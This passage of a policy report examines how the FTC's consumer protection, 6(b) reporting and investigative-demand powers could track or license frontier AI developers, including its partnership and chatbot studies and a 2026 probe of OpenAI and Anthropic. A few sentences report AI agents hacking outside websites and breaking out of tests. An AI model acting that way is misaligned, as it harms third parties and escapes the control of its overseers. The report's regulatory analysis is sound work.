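# The US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers as a tool for tracking or licensing AI development

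## Tracking, licensing and the FTC's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), created by Congress in 1914, is the US government's general consumer protection agency and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. Its main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The agency has used Section 5 against false advertisers, abusive telemarketers, companies that were careless with personal data and, more recently, companies that sell or use artificial intelligence. It can also order companies to hand over information, in some cases without suspecting them of wrongdoing.

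No federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a powerful AI model. Some lawyers have therefore gone through older statutes to see how far each would stretch. In July 2024 a team at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, published a memo that surveys them. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether existing law could support what they called "AI Oversight", a regime in which the US government would:

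- track and license the hardware used to make frontier AI systems
- track and license the creation of those systems
- license their dissemination

Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Tracking means the government regularly learns, by legal right, who is training or deploying these models and how. Licensing means a developer must get permission before training or releasing one.

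Bullock and colleagues concluded that a full tracking and licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. They ranked existing powers by likely usefulness and placed FTC consumer protection law fifth, behind the Defense Production Act (a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defense), export controls, emergency powers and conditions on federal funding. They saw a possible role for the FTC in tracking and licensing the creation of models and in licensing their release, but none in controlling hardware.

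The FTC chapter of *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* rates the use of these powers for licensing as unlikely and some part in tracking as "somewhat likely". The memo's summary table is more guarded, with only "may be used for tracking". These are predictions from July 2024 about what officials will do, and a good deal has changed since then. The team declined to estimate what a court would allow because too much would depend on the details of the scheme.

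The biggest change is the loss of an alternative to the FTC for gathering information from AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report to the government "on an ongoing basis". Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Commerce said in January 2024 that it had started to require reports, and Bullock and colleagues counted this as tracking already under way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That ended the memo's one working example of tracking AI creation, so the FTC's power to demand information matters more now than when the team ranked it.

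The revoked order is still a decent checklist for a tracker. It covered a model's training and the security around that training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), how the holder protected them, and how the model did in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. A tracker also needs to know how much computing power a training run uses, at least to decide which runs to ask about, and it needs to learn of incidents. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), AI companies had disclosed cases in which their agents got onto the internet and hacked outside websites. A tracker that relies on companies to volunteer such incidents will miss an unknown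 number of them.

A licensor needs all of that and a different kind of authority as well. It has to set criteria in advance, so that a developer knows what it must show. It also has to be able to refuse a license, which makes training or release unlawful for that developer, and to revoke one when a model turns out worse than the tests suggested. The most important difference is the default, since a licensing law makes the developer wait for government approval, while Section 5 lets it go ahead until the government proves a violation.

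### How an FTC case runs

Five commissioners lead the agency. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent to staggered seven-year terms, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, and no more than three may come from one party. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the rule allowing the President to remove a commissioner only for cause violates the Constitution. Older descriptions of the FTC as an independent agency relied on that rule and are now out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of such commissions now probably serve at the President's pleasure. Any FTC program to watch or restrain AI developers would therefore depend on the White House, and a new President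 could end it by replacing the commissioners.

A consumer protection case begins with a usually non-public investigation. Staff can send a civil investigative demand, the FTC's civil subpoena, for documents, objects, testimony or written answers. The recipient can ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC cannot punish it directly. The agency has to petition a federal district court, and the company faces contempt penalties only if it defies the court (FTC, 2025). A well-funded developer could delay disclosure for months this way, which matters if the goal is to track training runs while they are happening.

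If the Commission finds "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. Many companies then settle by signing an agreement, without admitting liability, that gives up their right to challenge it in court. The FTC takes public comment on the agreement, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. The final agreement is a consent order, a binding set of duties that can last for years.

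A company that contests an FTC complaint gets a trial inside the agency before an administrative law judge, who writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, the same body that issued the complaint. A company that loses there has sixty days to petition a federal court of appeals, which must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The Supreme Court may then take the case. The FTC can also take a quicker route under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act by asking a federal district court directly for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct.

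A company does not ordinarily owe a civil penalty the first time it violates Section 5. Penalties apply when a company violates a final order or a trade regulation rule, which is a binding FTC rule that defines particular practices as unfair or deceptive. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts each year for inflation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation.

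A case against one company can bind the rest of an industry in one way. If the Commission wins a litigated order against a practice, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. The U.S. Code expressly excludes consent orders from this provision, so a settlement with one AI developer, however strict, creates no penalty risk for a competitor that never signed it. The competitor may treat the settlement as a warning or wait for the Commission to sue.

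The statute allows a complaint against a company that "has been or is using" an unlawful practice, so the procedure generally applies only after the conduct has begun. Section 13(b) also covers a company that is "about to violate" the law, so the FTC could in principle ask a judge to halt a release before it happened. The FTC would still have to convince the judge that the particular release was likely to be illegal.

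The FTC already has experience with mandatory advance notice through its review of mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait before closing the deal. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies have no duty to supply it, but they cannot legally close the deal until they do. This is the nearest thing the FTC has to a permission system. Since a 2003 act of Congress, brand-name and generic drug manufacturers have also had to file certain agreements with both agencies within ten business days. The FTC neither approves nor rejects these agreements, so the requirement is close to pure tracking. Both systems rest on statutes Congress wrote for the purpose rather than on the FTC's consumer protection powers, and no comparable system exists for AI training runs.

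### What counts as unfair, and what counts as deceptive

Any FTC action against an AI developer under Section 5 must meet one of two tests. The unfairness test is in the statute, at Section 5(n), and the FTC must prove every part of it. A case against Ring, which makes home security cameras, shows how the parts work. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, recalls the FTC's allegation that Ring's weak security practices let employees and hackers look through cameras in customers' bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries.

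1. *Substantial injury.* The practice must cause serious harm to consumers or be likely to. A stranger watching a child's room through a camera that the parents bought for safety is an obvious candidate.
2. *Not reasonably avoidable.* Consumers must have had no sensible way to protect themselves. A camera's owner cannot inspect the maker's servers or find out which employees have access to the video.
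3. *Not outweighed by benefits.* The harm must exceed whatever good the practice does for consumers or for competition. Loose access controls may save a company money, but it is hard to see what the people on camera gain from them.

The word "likely" gives the FTC some room to act before harm occurs. The third part of the test makes it harder to challenge the release of a general-purpose AI model itself, because the model has very many uses and its developer would cite the benefits of all of them. The FTC could more easily challenge a missing safeguard, as it did with Ring, where nobody argued that home cameras should not exist. The test therefore suits a system of minimum safety duties better than a power to block a model.

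Section 5(n) also allows the FTC to treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for the finding, a limit that AI policy papers tend to skip. An argument that a training run is unfair because the nation has an interest in safe AI would fail for this reason alone. The agency would need evidence of harm to consumers.

The deception test also has three parts. It comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress to pull together decades of cases. The letter is a policy statement, which explains how the agency reads the law but creates no new duties.

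The company must have made a representation or omission, or followed a practice, that is likely to mislead. In a bait and switch, for example, a shop advertises a cheap television it does not intend to sell, to attract customers and sell them a more expensive one. The FTC has to show only that the advertisement was likely to mislead people, not that it actually did.

The FTC judges whether a claim is deceptive by how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. In the FTC's own example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but selling pastry made elsewhere under that name is not legally deceptive. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

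The claim must also be material, which means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. If a shopper pays more for a smoke alarm because the box promises a ten-year battery, the promise is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of safety claims. Obvious boasting falls outside the test, but the Commission does not excuse every boast. It once refused to excuse an advertisement that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerations.

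A developer that publishes false claims about how it tests its models risks liability under this test, at least if customers care about the claims, but the risk is much lower if it publishes nothing. Under the 1983 statement, an omission is deceptive when it makes something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation about the product, but not merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. Section 5 therefore contains no general duty to disclose, and a regulator tracking AI development cannot use the deception test to create one.

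*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* draws on both tests to argue for something like licensing. It notes that unfairness covers likely harm, that the FTC has read "unfair" broadly in recent decades, and that the agency can sometimes reach a company that gave others the means to deceive. If courts accepted that releasing a model without following good safety practice is itself unfair or deceptive, the FTC could sue developers one at a time and settle on terms that include safety practices and outside audits. The industry would then face "something resembling a licensing regime". Bullock and colleagues offered this as a stopgap and said it would not be a lasting substitute for a real licensing regime.

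The argument depends mostly on the "if", and one step looks weaker than the memo suggests. The team wrote that a commercial model capable of mass-producing personalized disinformation would likely violate the ban on deception. But a capability is not a representation, and the developer may have told its customers the truth about the product. The people fooled by the disinformation have no dealings with the developer. The deception claim would then depend on the supply-of-means theory, and FTC commissioners have disagreed about how far that theory goes. An unfairness claim is sounder because people harmed by someone else's use of a model never chose the model, which makes it easy to show that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

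### Who and what is out of reach

Section 5 exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers, whatever they do. Common carriers include companies that offer transport or telecommunications to the general public. Meatpackers are also largely exempt because another law covers them. The bank exemption matters somewhat for AI because a large bank can afford to train its own models.

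Nonprofits are outside for a different reason. The Act's definition of a corporation covers only a body "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members", which most charities and universities do not fit. The leading commercial developers do fit it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and OpenAI runs its business through one. The gap is university laboratories and groups such as the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that has trained and released its own language models. The FTC can still demand information from nonprofits, because it can send a civil investigative demand to a witness as well as to a suspect. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) connects the 2026 investigation with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

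Section 5 currently covers foreign developers if their practices cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve important conduct there, so a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to Americans is not exempt merely because it is Chinese. Congress added this provision in 2006, and under the U.S. Code it lapses on September 30, 2027 unless Congress extends it again. The statute does not solve the problem of collecting a penalty from a company with no US assets.

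The harder limit is that Section 5(n) refers to injury to consumers, while much of the concern about frontier models is about other harms. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights injures the developer and perhaps the country. A developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its laboratory may have no customers for that model, yet a licensor would want to step in during training and internal use. A terrorist group that gets a model's help with a biological weapon would injure consumers along with everyone else, but commentators whom Bullock and colleagues cite call the unfairness power an "awkward tool" for such cases, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

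The FTC's consumer protection leadership has also shown little wish to read the statute broadly. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs that work, argued in his September 2025 speech that the agency should use Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test of Section 5(n). He accused the previous leadership of behaving like "a roving legislature" on privacy. He was speaking for himself, but his views may soon carry more weight, because President Trump nominated him in November 2026 for an open seat on the Commission. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported that the Senate would hear him on December 1. Under him the agency has sued Uber, Amazon and Live Nation over alleged deception, but these are ordinary consumer cases, very different from licensing AI models.

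### The powers, sorted by use

*Federal Trade Commission*, a profile of the agency by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, divides the FTC's powers into investigation, enforcement and rulemaking. The investigative powers are mostly useful for tracking. The enforcement and rulemaking powers are relevant to licensing. Each lets the FTC forbid a practice or attach conditions to it, but none expressly lets the agency require a permit.

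| Power | What the FTC can do with it | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| 6(b) order | Demand annual or special written reports from a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing | Tracking |
| Civil investigative demand (Section 20) | Demand documents, answers and testimony while investigating a possible violation | Tracking |
| Information sharing (Section 6(f)) | Pass confidential material to other law enforcement agencies, under safeguards | Tracking |
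| Complaint and consent order (Section 5) | Impose duties such as audits and safety practices on one company at a time | Both |
| Injunction (Section 13(b)) | Ask a court to stop a practice that is under way or about to begin | Licensing |
| Trade regulation rule (Section 18) | Define a prevalent practice as unfair or deceptive for every company the rule covers | Both |

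## Compulsory reports: the AI partnership and chatbot studies

Section 6(b) is the FTC power closest to a ready-made tracking tool. Bullock and colleagues gave it only three sentences in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* and concluded that it "could be useful for tracking AI Creation". Since then the FTC has finished one 6(b) study of AI companies and started another, and the two studies give a fair idea of what the power can do.

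### What the FTC can demand

Section 6(b), in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the Commission order a company to file annual reports, special reports or both, and to answer specific questions in writing. The questions can cover the company's organization, business, conduct, practices, management, and relations with other companies and individuals. The Commission chooses the form of the report, sets a reasonable deadline and can require an oath.

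Under that text, the FTC can send a company a 6(b) order because it wants to understand the company's business, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. By contrast, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the subpoenas that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October 2026 came out of an investigation.

The text also has no mention of consumer injury, which an unfairness case requires. The FTC can therefore ask about things it probably could not sue over, such as a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

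The exemptions for banks and common carriers apply here too, but the FTC can still require answers from an exempt company when it needs them to study a company or industry that is not exempt. To track AI development, for example, it could question a telephone company about an AI developer that leases data center space from it.

The Commission starts a study by voting for a resolution that sets the subject. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which opened the chatbot study, cites Section 6 of the FTC Act along with Sections 9 and 10, which provide for enforcement. Under Section 9, the Attorney General can, at the FTC's request, ask a federal district court to order compliance. A company that still refuses risks contempt of court.

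Under Section 10, the FTC sends a notice of default to a company that misses its deadline, and if the company still has not filed thirty days later, it owes the government a fine for each day of delay. Congress set the fine at $100 a day in 1914, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $698 by 2025, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Lying carries a much heavier penalty under the same section, which makes a willfully false statement in a required report a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

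The law restricts what the FTC can do with the answers. Section 6(f) forbids it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can share such material with a federal or state law enforcement agency, but only after an officer of that agency certifies that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. This condition is a poor fit for AI tracking because it excludes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, which has technical staff who could make sense of a developer's test results but does not enforce the law.

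### The AI partnership study

In January 2024 the Commission voted to study three partnerships in which a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) had invested billions of dollars in an AI developer. It sent orders to Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, Amazon and its partner Anthropic, and Google's parent company Alphabet, which had also invested in Anthropic. Staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

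Each company had to hand over its partnership agreements and explain the strategy behind them. The FTC asked how far the partners influenced each other's decisions, including those on product launches, prices and hiring. It asked for senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and their documents since January 2022 on exclusive or privileged access. It also asked what the companies had told other governments.

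None of the questions covered the size of training runs, the protection of model weights or the results of safety tests. The study was mainly about competition, and anyone using such a study to track AI development would have to write different questions.

Much of the money was public knowledge before the study. The report collects the following figures from press coverage and company announcements:

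| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The developers had promised to spend a large part of the investment on computing from the investor, an arrangement that FTC staff called "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it.

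The orders gave the FTC the companies' internal reasoning, which it could hardly have learned from press releases. At least one cloud provider had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate deals, but the internal documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another wrote that it ran little risk in building computing capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

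The documents also showed how much the cloud providers could find out about their partners' models. More than one partnership gave the provider access to core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. Providers could learn a model's specifications and how its developer built, tested and deployed it. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. One company described engineers who worked inside the partner firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud.

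These findings matter for tracking because they mean that someone outside the developer often knows about a frontier model before the public does. The FTC can send orders to both sides of a partnership and check one company's answers against the other's. Executive Order 14110's reporting scheme for model developers relied on what each developer said about itself and had no such check built in.

The public learned much less than the FTC did, and a tracking program run this way would mostly inform officials. Staff aggregated or anonymized the confidential material to comply with Section 6(f), so the published report often describes what "one CSP partner" wrote without naming the company. The FTC also blacked out many passages.

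The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published the report on January 17, 2025, just under a year after announcing the study. That is fast for a 6(b) study, since the FTC's study of social media and video streaming companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. But a year is still a long time in AI. In November 2024, after the companies had stopped submitting documents, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic and announced that its cloud business would be Anthropic's "primary training partner", so FTC staff had to rely on a public announcement for that information.

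The commissioners disagreed about what such a quick study could prove. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the report but dissented from its chapter on "Areas to Watch", in which staff discussed how the partnerships might limit other companies' access to computing power and talent, and make it hard for developers to change providers. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he called this speculation. The study had covered only three partnerships among five companies, and staff had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson told readers to skip the chapter or "read it with tremendous skepticism".

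Ferguson was right that the study could not support forecasts about the industry, though staff had hedged most of theirs. His objection does little to weaken the case for tracking, because a tracker mostly needs facts about particular companies, and he praised that part of the report. He agreed that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, and he thought the speed of AI development might have justified a quick and narrow study. But he warned the Commission not to "charge headlong to regulate AI", so his support for collecting information does not imply support for licensing.

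### The companion chatbot study

Ferguson became chairman three days later. Under him, the Commission began another AI study in September 2025, on chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. According to the FTC's announcement, the Commission voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the seven orders went to six corporate groups.

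The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from delivery to file a sworn report answering 23 numbered items. Each company had to tell FTC staff within the first 14 days which questions it could not fully answer and who held the missing information. The FTC's secretary, Tabor (2025), asked in a covering letter for a call by September 25 to settle the timing and format. Companies could also propose narrower searches, so the deadline was partly negotiable.

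Many of the questions are close to what a frontier AI tracker would ask. Each company had to:

- name the AI model behind each product and, if it built the model itself, describe the training data
- explain how it trained, fine-tuned, red-teamed and audited the model
- set out its standards for deployment, with the measurements and thresholds it used to decide whether a version met them
- list every safeguard it considered before and after release, and say why it rejected the ones it did not adopt
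- give the job title and expertise of whoever approved each version
- describe how it looked for harm after release, whether through automated review, human review or complaints

The order also covered products a company was still developing or planned to deploy in the United States, and any concerns employees had raised. A full answer would have given the government advance notice of some releases and a record of internal safety disputes.

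The FTC defined a companion product as any program that uses generative AI to simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational or professional advice, or entertainment. That definition easily covers ChatGPT, as well as apps that simulate a friend or romantic partner. The FTC thus asked a frontier developer, in an order about protecting children, how it trains and tests a general-purpose model. This suggests that it could ask the same questions in an order about frontier models.

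The chatbot study left gaps for anyone tracking AI development. The FTC did not ask how much computing power the companies used in training or how they protected their model weights, and it sent no order to Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft. Its questions about harm concerned the effects of a chatbot's design and use, so a company could answer them without discussing whether its model would help someone write malware.

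The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost fifteen months after it sent the orders. It had already published its report by this stage of the partnership study. Section 6(b) sets no deadline for the FTC to report, so the lack of findings does not mean the companies filed late, and they may well have filed everything on time. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government has learned anything from the study.

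### Can a study become a standing program?

Both AI studies were single exercises. For tracking, the FTC would have to send its questions again every year or every quarter.

The statute's reference to "annual" reports would help the FTC justify a continuing reporting program. Bullock and colleagues observed in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that Executive Order 14110 made unusual use of the Defense Production Act, since past surveys under that law had been snapshots of an industry rather than continuing programs. The FTC would have an easier argument because Congress provided for recurring reports in Section 6(b) in 1914, and the FTC has used the section to require them.

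The longest-running example is tobacco. In 1967 the FTC began publishing reports on cigarette sales and advertising, at first because a cigarette labeling law required it to report to Congress. It has continued the series by using 6(b) orders to collect sales and promotional spending figures from the largest manufacturers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* mentions in a footnote that these studies "have spanned decades".

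Cigarettes are an easy case, though. The same few manufacturers dominate the market year after year, and they already track how many packs they sell and how much they spend. Publishing figures that are a year old does little harm. An AI tracker would have to revise its questions as training methods changed, and year-old figures would describe models that developers had already replaced.

The FTC also used Section 6(b) to collect quarterly financial reports from many companies, until the Census Bureau took over in the early 1980s. In 1980, Congress instructed the FTC to reduce the burden of these reports on small businesses, and the instruction is still in the U.S. Code. Congress therefore knew that the FTC was demanding quarterly reports and responded by trimming the program, which is good evidence that "annual or special" does not rule out quarterly reports.

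The line-of-business program of the 1970s is a better guide to how AI developers might react. Large companies often publish one set of accounts for many businesses, which makes it hard to see where they earn their profits. In 1974 the FTC ordered several hundred of the largest American manufacturers to break down their sales, costs and profits by type of product. Many refused and went to court.

They faced a strong precedent. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had demanded reports from salt producers to check whether they were obeying an earlier order about their pricing. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, comparing it to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The Court held that a demand for information is lawful if the inquiry is within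 the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that an inquiry could be so sweeping and so unrelated to its subject that it exceeded the agency's power, but few demands fail this test.

In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the same approach in *In re FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* and upheld the FTC's orders. It also rejected the argument that the FTC should have followed the formal procedure for making a rule. That part of the ruling would matter to an AI program because FTC rulemaking can take years.

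The FTC won in court, but the litigation delayed its work. The appeals court ruled four years after the first orders, and the agency did not publish its first year of data, covering 1973, until 1979. It collected no data for any year after 1977. A group of AI developers making the same argument would probably lose more quickly now that two courts have rejected it, but even one year of litigation could last longer than a generation of models.

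In 1980, Congress then passed amendments that let the FTC use the line-of-business data only for statistics and allowed only designated, sworn staff to see an individual company's report. The amendments also banned the FTC from giving identifiable data to the public or any other federal agency. If Congress put the same limits on an AI program, it would be nearly useless for safety, because the FTC could publish the total number of large training runs but could not tell the Pentagon or the Commerce Department which company was running them.

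The same law shows that Congress is willing to restrict the FTC's power to study a whole industry. Since 1980, the FTC has been able to study insurance only when a majority of the Senate or House committee that oversees the agency requests it, and its authority for each study expires at the end of the Congress in which the study was requested. Section 6(b) gives an AI tracking program a firm legal basis, but Congress could restrict that authority too, and AI developers have the money and lobbyists to seek such a restriction.

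### Why the FTC stops short of ten companies

The FTC sent the partnership orders to five companies, the chatbot orders to seven, and the social media orders to nine. It also sent orders to eight companies for its study of surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. The FTC (2025) lists that study among its AI work. Each study covers fewer than ten companies because of the Paperwork Reduction Act.

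That law applies when a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", which includes companies. The agency must first publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then submits the questions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, which takes further comments and has up to 60 days to decide. Approval lasts at most three years. If an agency skips the process, the people it questions can refuse to answer without penalty. The law covers general 6(b) studies but exempts civil investigative demands.

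The government counts everyone an agency questions within a twelve-month period toward the threshold of ten, including separately incorporated subsidiaries that the original recipient is likely to ask for information. This probably explains why the FTC, in its chatbot order, told companies not to seek information from their separately incorporated subsidiaries and to report only what they already had. It may also explain why Instagram received its own order.

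Frontier AI raises a more serious complication. Under OMB's rules, an agency that questions all or a "substantial majority" of an industry is presumed to be questioning ten or more persons, even if the industry has fewer members. Nine companies are a tiny part of the AI industry as a whole, but they might be nearly all of the companies that train frontier models. The FTC would choose them for that reason, yet the more of these companies it covered, the weaker its claim to the exemption would be.

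The FTC could ask OMB for approval, as it has done repeatedly for its tobacco orders. Approval would also let it question more than nine companies. If OMB refused, a multi-member commission such as the FTC could legally override the refusal by majority vote. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, commissioners who voted to override could lose their jobs, so in practice a standing program would need the President's consent.

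### A worked example: quarterly reports from nine developers

If the FTC decided to collect quarterly reports on large training runs, it might include seven companies already covered by its two AI studies: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It could add two more and stay below ten.

The Commission would first need a resolution with a purpose that falls within its authority. "To study how developers of the largest AI models train, secure, test and release them, and the effects on consumers and competition" should be safe under *Morton Salt*. A resolution that spoke only of national defense would invite a challenge, because defense is not the FTC's job. The order itself could be short, using the revoked executive order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations:

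1. List every training run that you started, continued or finished this quarter, or plan to start next quarter, and that you expect to exceed 10^26 operations in total. Give the dates, the computing used so far and your method of estimating it.
2. For each run, name the data centers, the owner of the chips and any cloud provider.
3. State who outside your company holds or can obtain the resulting model weights. Describe how you protect the weights and any known unauthorized access.
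4. For each model from such a run, report your tests for dangerous capabilities, the results, the thresholds you applied and the safeguards you considered but rejected.
5. State when you began or plan to begin using each model inside the company and when you released or plan to release it. Describe any incident in which it acted outside the limits you had set.

Questions 3 to 5 draw heavily on what the executive order covered and on the chatbot order's items on testing. The timetable below also uses the chatbot order's deadlines of 14 and 45 days. It assumes that OMB takes its full 60 days where the FTC needs approval, that the FTC sends any notice of default the day after a missed deadline, and that later reports follow every 90 days.

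| Step | Without OMB approval | With OMB approval |
|---|---|---|
| FTC publishes its draft questions for comment | Not needed | Day 0 |
| FTC submits the questions to OMB | Not needed | Day 60 |
| Commission votes and delivers the orders | Day 0 | Day 120 |
| Companies say which answers they lack | Day 14 | Day 134 |
| First sworn reports fall due | Day 45 | Day 165 |
| Daily fines become possible for a company in default | Day 76 | Day 196 |
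| Second reports fall due | Day 135 | Day 255 |

These are best-case estimates, because drafting, answering public comments and negotiating with nine sets of lawyers would all add time. The FTC could still plausibly have its first reports within about six months of publishing the questions. Skipping OMB review would save four months, but a developer might then refuse to answer, and a court might agree that it did not have to.

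A developer that ignored the order for 60 days after its notice of default would owe $41,880 at $698 a day if every day counts, or $20,940 if counting begins only after the thirty-day grace period. All nine developers together would owe at most $376,920. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, a remark that FTC staff quoted in the partnership report. A billion dollars is about 24,000 times the $41,880 fine.

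The fine is too small to deter a developer that wanted to keep a training run secret, so the FTC would have to rely on a court order under Section 9, which could take months. If Congress wanted to make this power useful for tracking, raising the fine would be a simple first step. The base penalty for violating a final FTC order is $10,000, compared with the $100 that Congress set here.

Even with perfect compliance, the program would have large gaps. The FTC can send an order only to a company it knows about. A start-up that rented enough chips for a frontier training run would not be on the list, and adding it as a tenth recipient within the same year would trigger the Paperwork Reduction Act. A known developer could also keep a run just below the threshold, or build a dangerous model with less computing power as methods improve.

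The FTC could partly fix this by using the partnership study's recipients. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers as well as developers, so the FTC could ask them which customers are renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, without adding anyone to the list. This would still miss companies that own their chips. Privacy law would also limit the answers. In the chatbot order, the FTC told companies not to hand over customer records protected by the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts what communications and remote computing services can disclose. The FTC would therefore have to limit the question to basic customer details, and might need a subpoena to get them.

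Section 6(b) orders are harder to enforce against foreign laboratories. The section covers any company whose business affects US commerce, which in principle could include a Chinese developer with American users. But a developer with no office, staff or assets in the United States can ignore the order and any fine or court ruling that follows. The FTC could ask American cloud providers about their foreign customers, but it would not learn much about training in a Chinese data center.

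Quarterly reports would also arrive late, since a developer could start an unplanned run the day after filing and the FTC might not hear of it for three months. Asking about plans for the next quarter would shorten this delay for training runs, which companies have to prepare well in advance. It would not help with a stolen model or an agent that breaks out of a test, where the first few days matter most. The FTC could try to order a special report within days of any such incident, but its cigarette and financial reports followed a fixed schedule, so they are not a precedent for that.

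## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer's quarterly report could arrive weeks after an AI agent broke out of a test and did damage. When agents did break out in the summer of 2026, the FTC sought details using a different power, the civil investigative demand. The agency can send one at any time, but only when it is investigating a possible violation of the law. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts these demands, so the FTC can send them to ten or more companies without White House approval.

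### How a demand works

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the Commission send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices. The agency's dispute with the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), a nonprofit that publishes treatment guidelines, is a useful example because the Commission published its side. The FTC was investigating possibly deceptive claims about medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* gives the dates.

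1. *Resolution.* The Commission votes for a resolution that describes a subject to investigate, and a single commissioner can then sign demands under it. The FTC sent WPATH's demand under a 2019 resolution on health products and a 2021 resolution on practices affecting children, so it did not need a new one. In November 2023 the Commission voted 3–0 for a similar resolution on products and services that use AI, claim to use it or claim to detect it. That resolution lasts ten years.
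2. *Service.* The FTC delivers the demand, which must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. WPATH's demand had the date January 15, 2026, and answers were due on February 16.
3. *Negotiation.* The recipient's lawyers meet FTC staff to argue about scope and timing. WPATH met them on January 30 and February 3. Staff changed some of the questions and offered more time if WPATH would give up its right to challenge the demand before the Commission.
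4. *Petition to quash.* WPATH asked the Commission on February 9 to cancel its demand, and the Commission refused. The FTC publishes both the petition and its ruling, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file.
5. *Court enforcement.* If the FTC then has to go to court for an order, the legal test favors it. Ferguson cites rulings under which judges accept the FTC's own view of what is relevant unless it is "obviously wrong".

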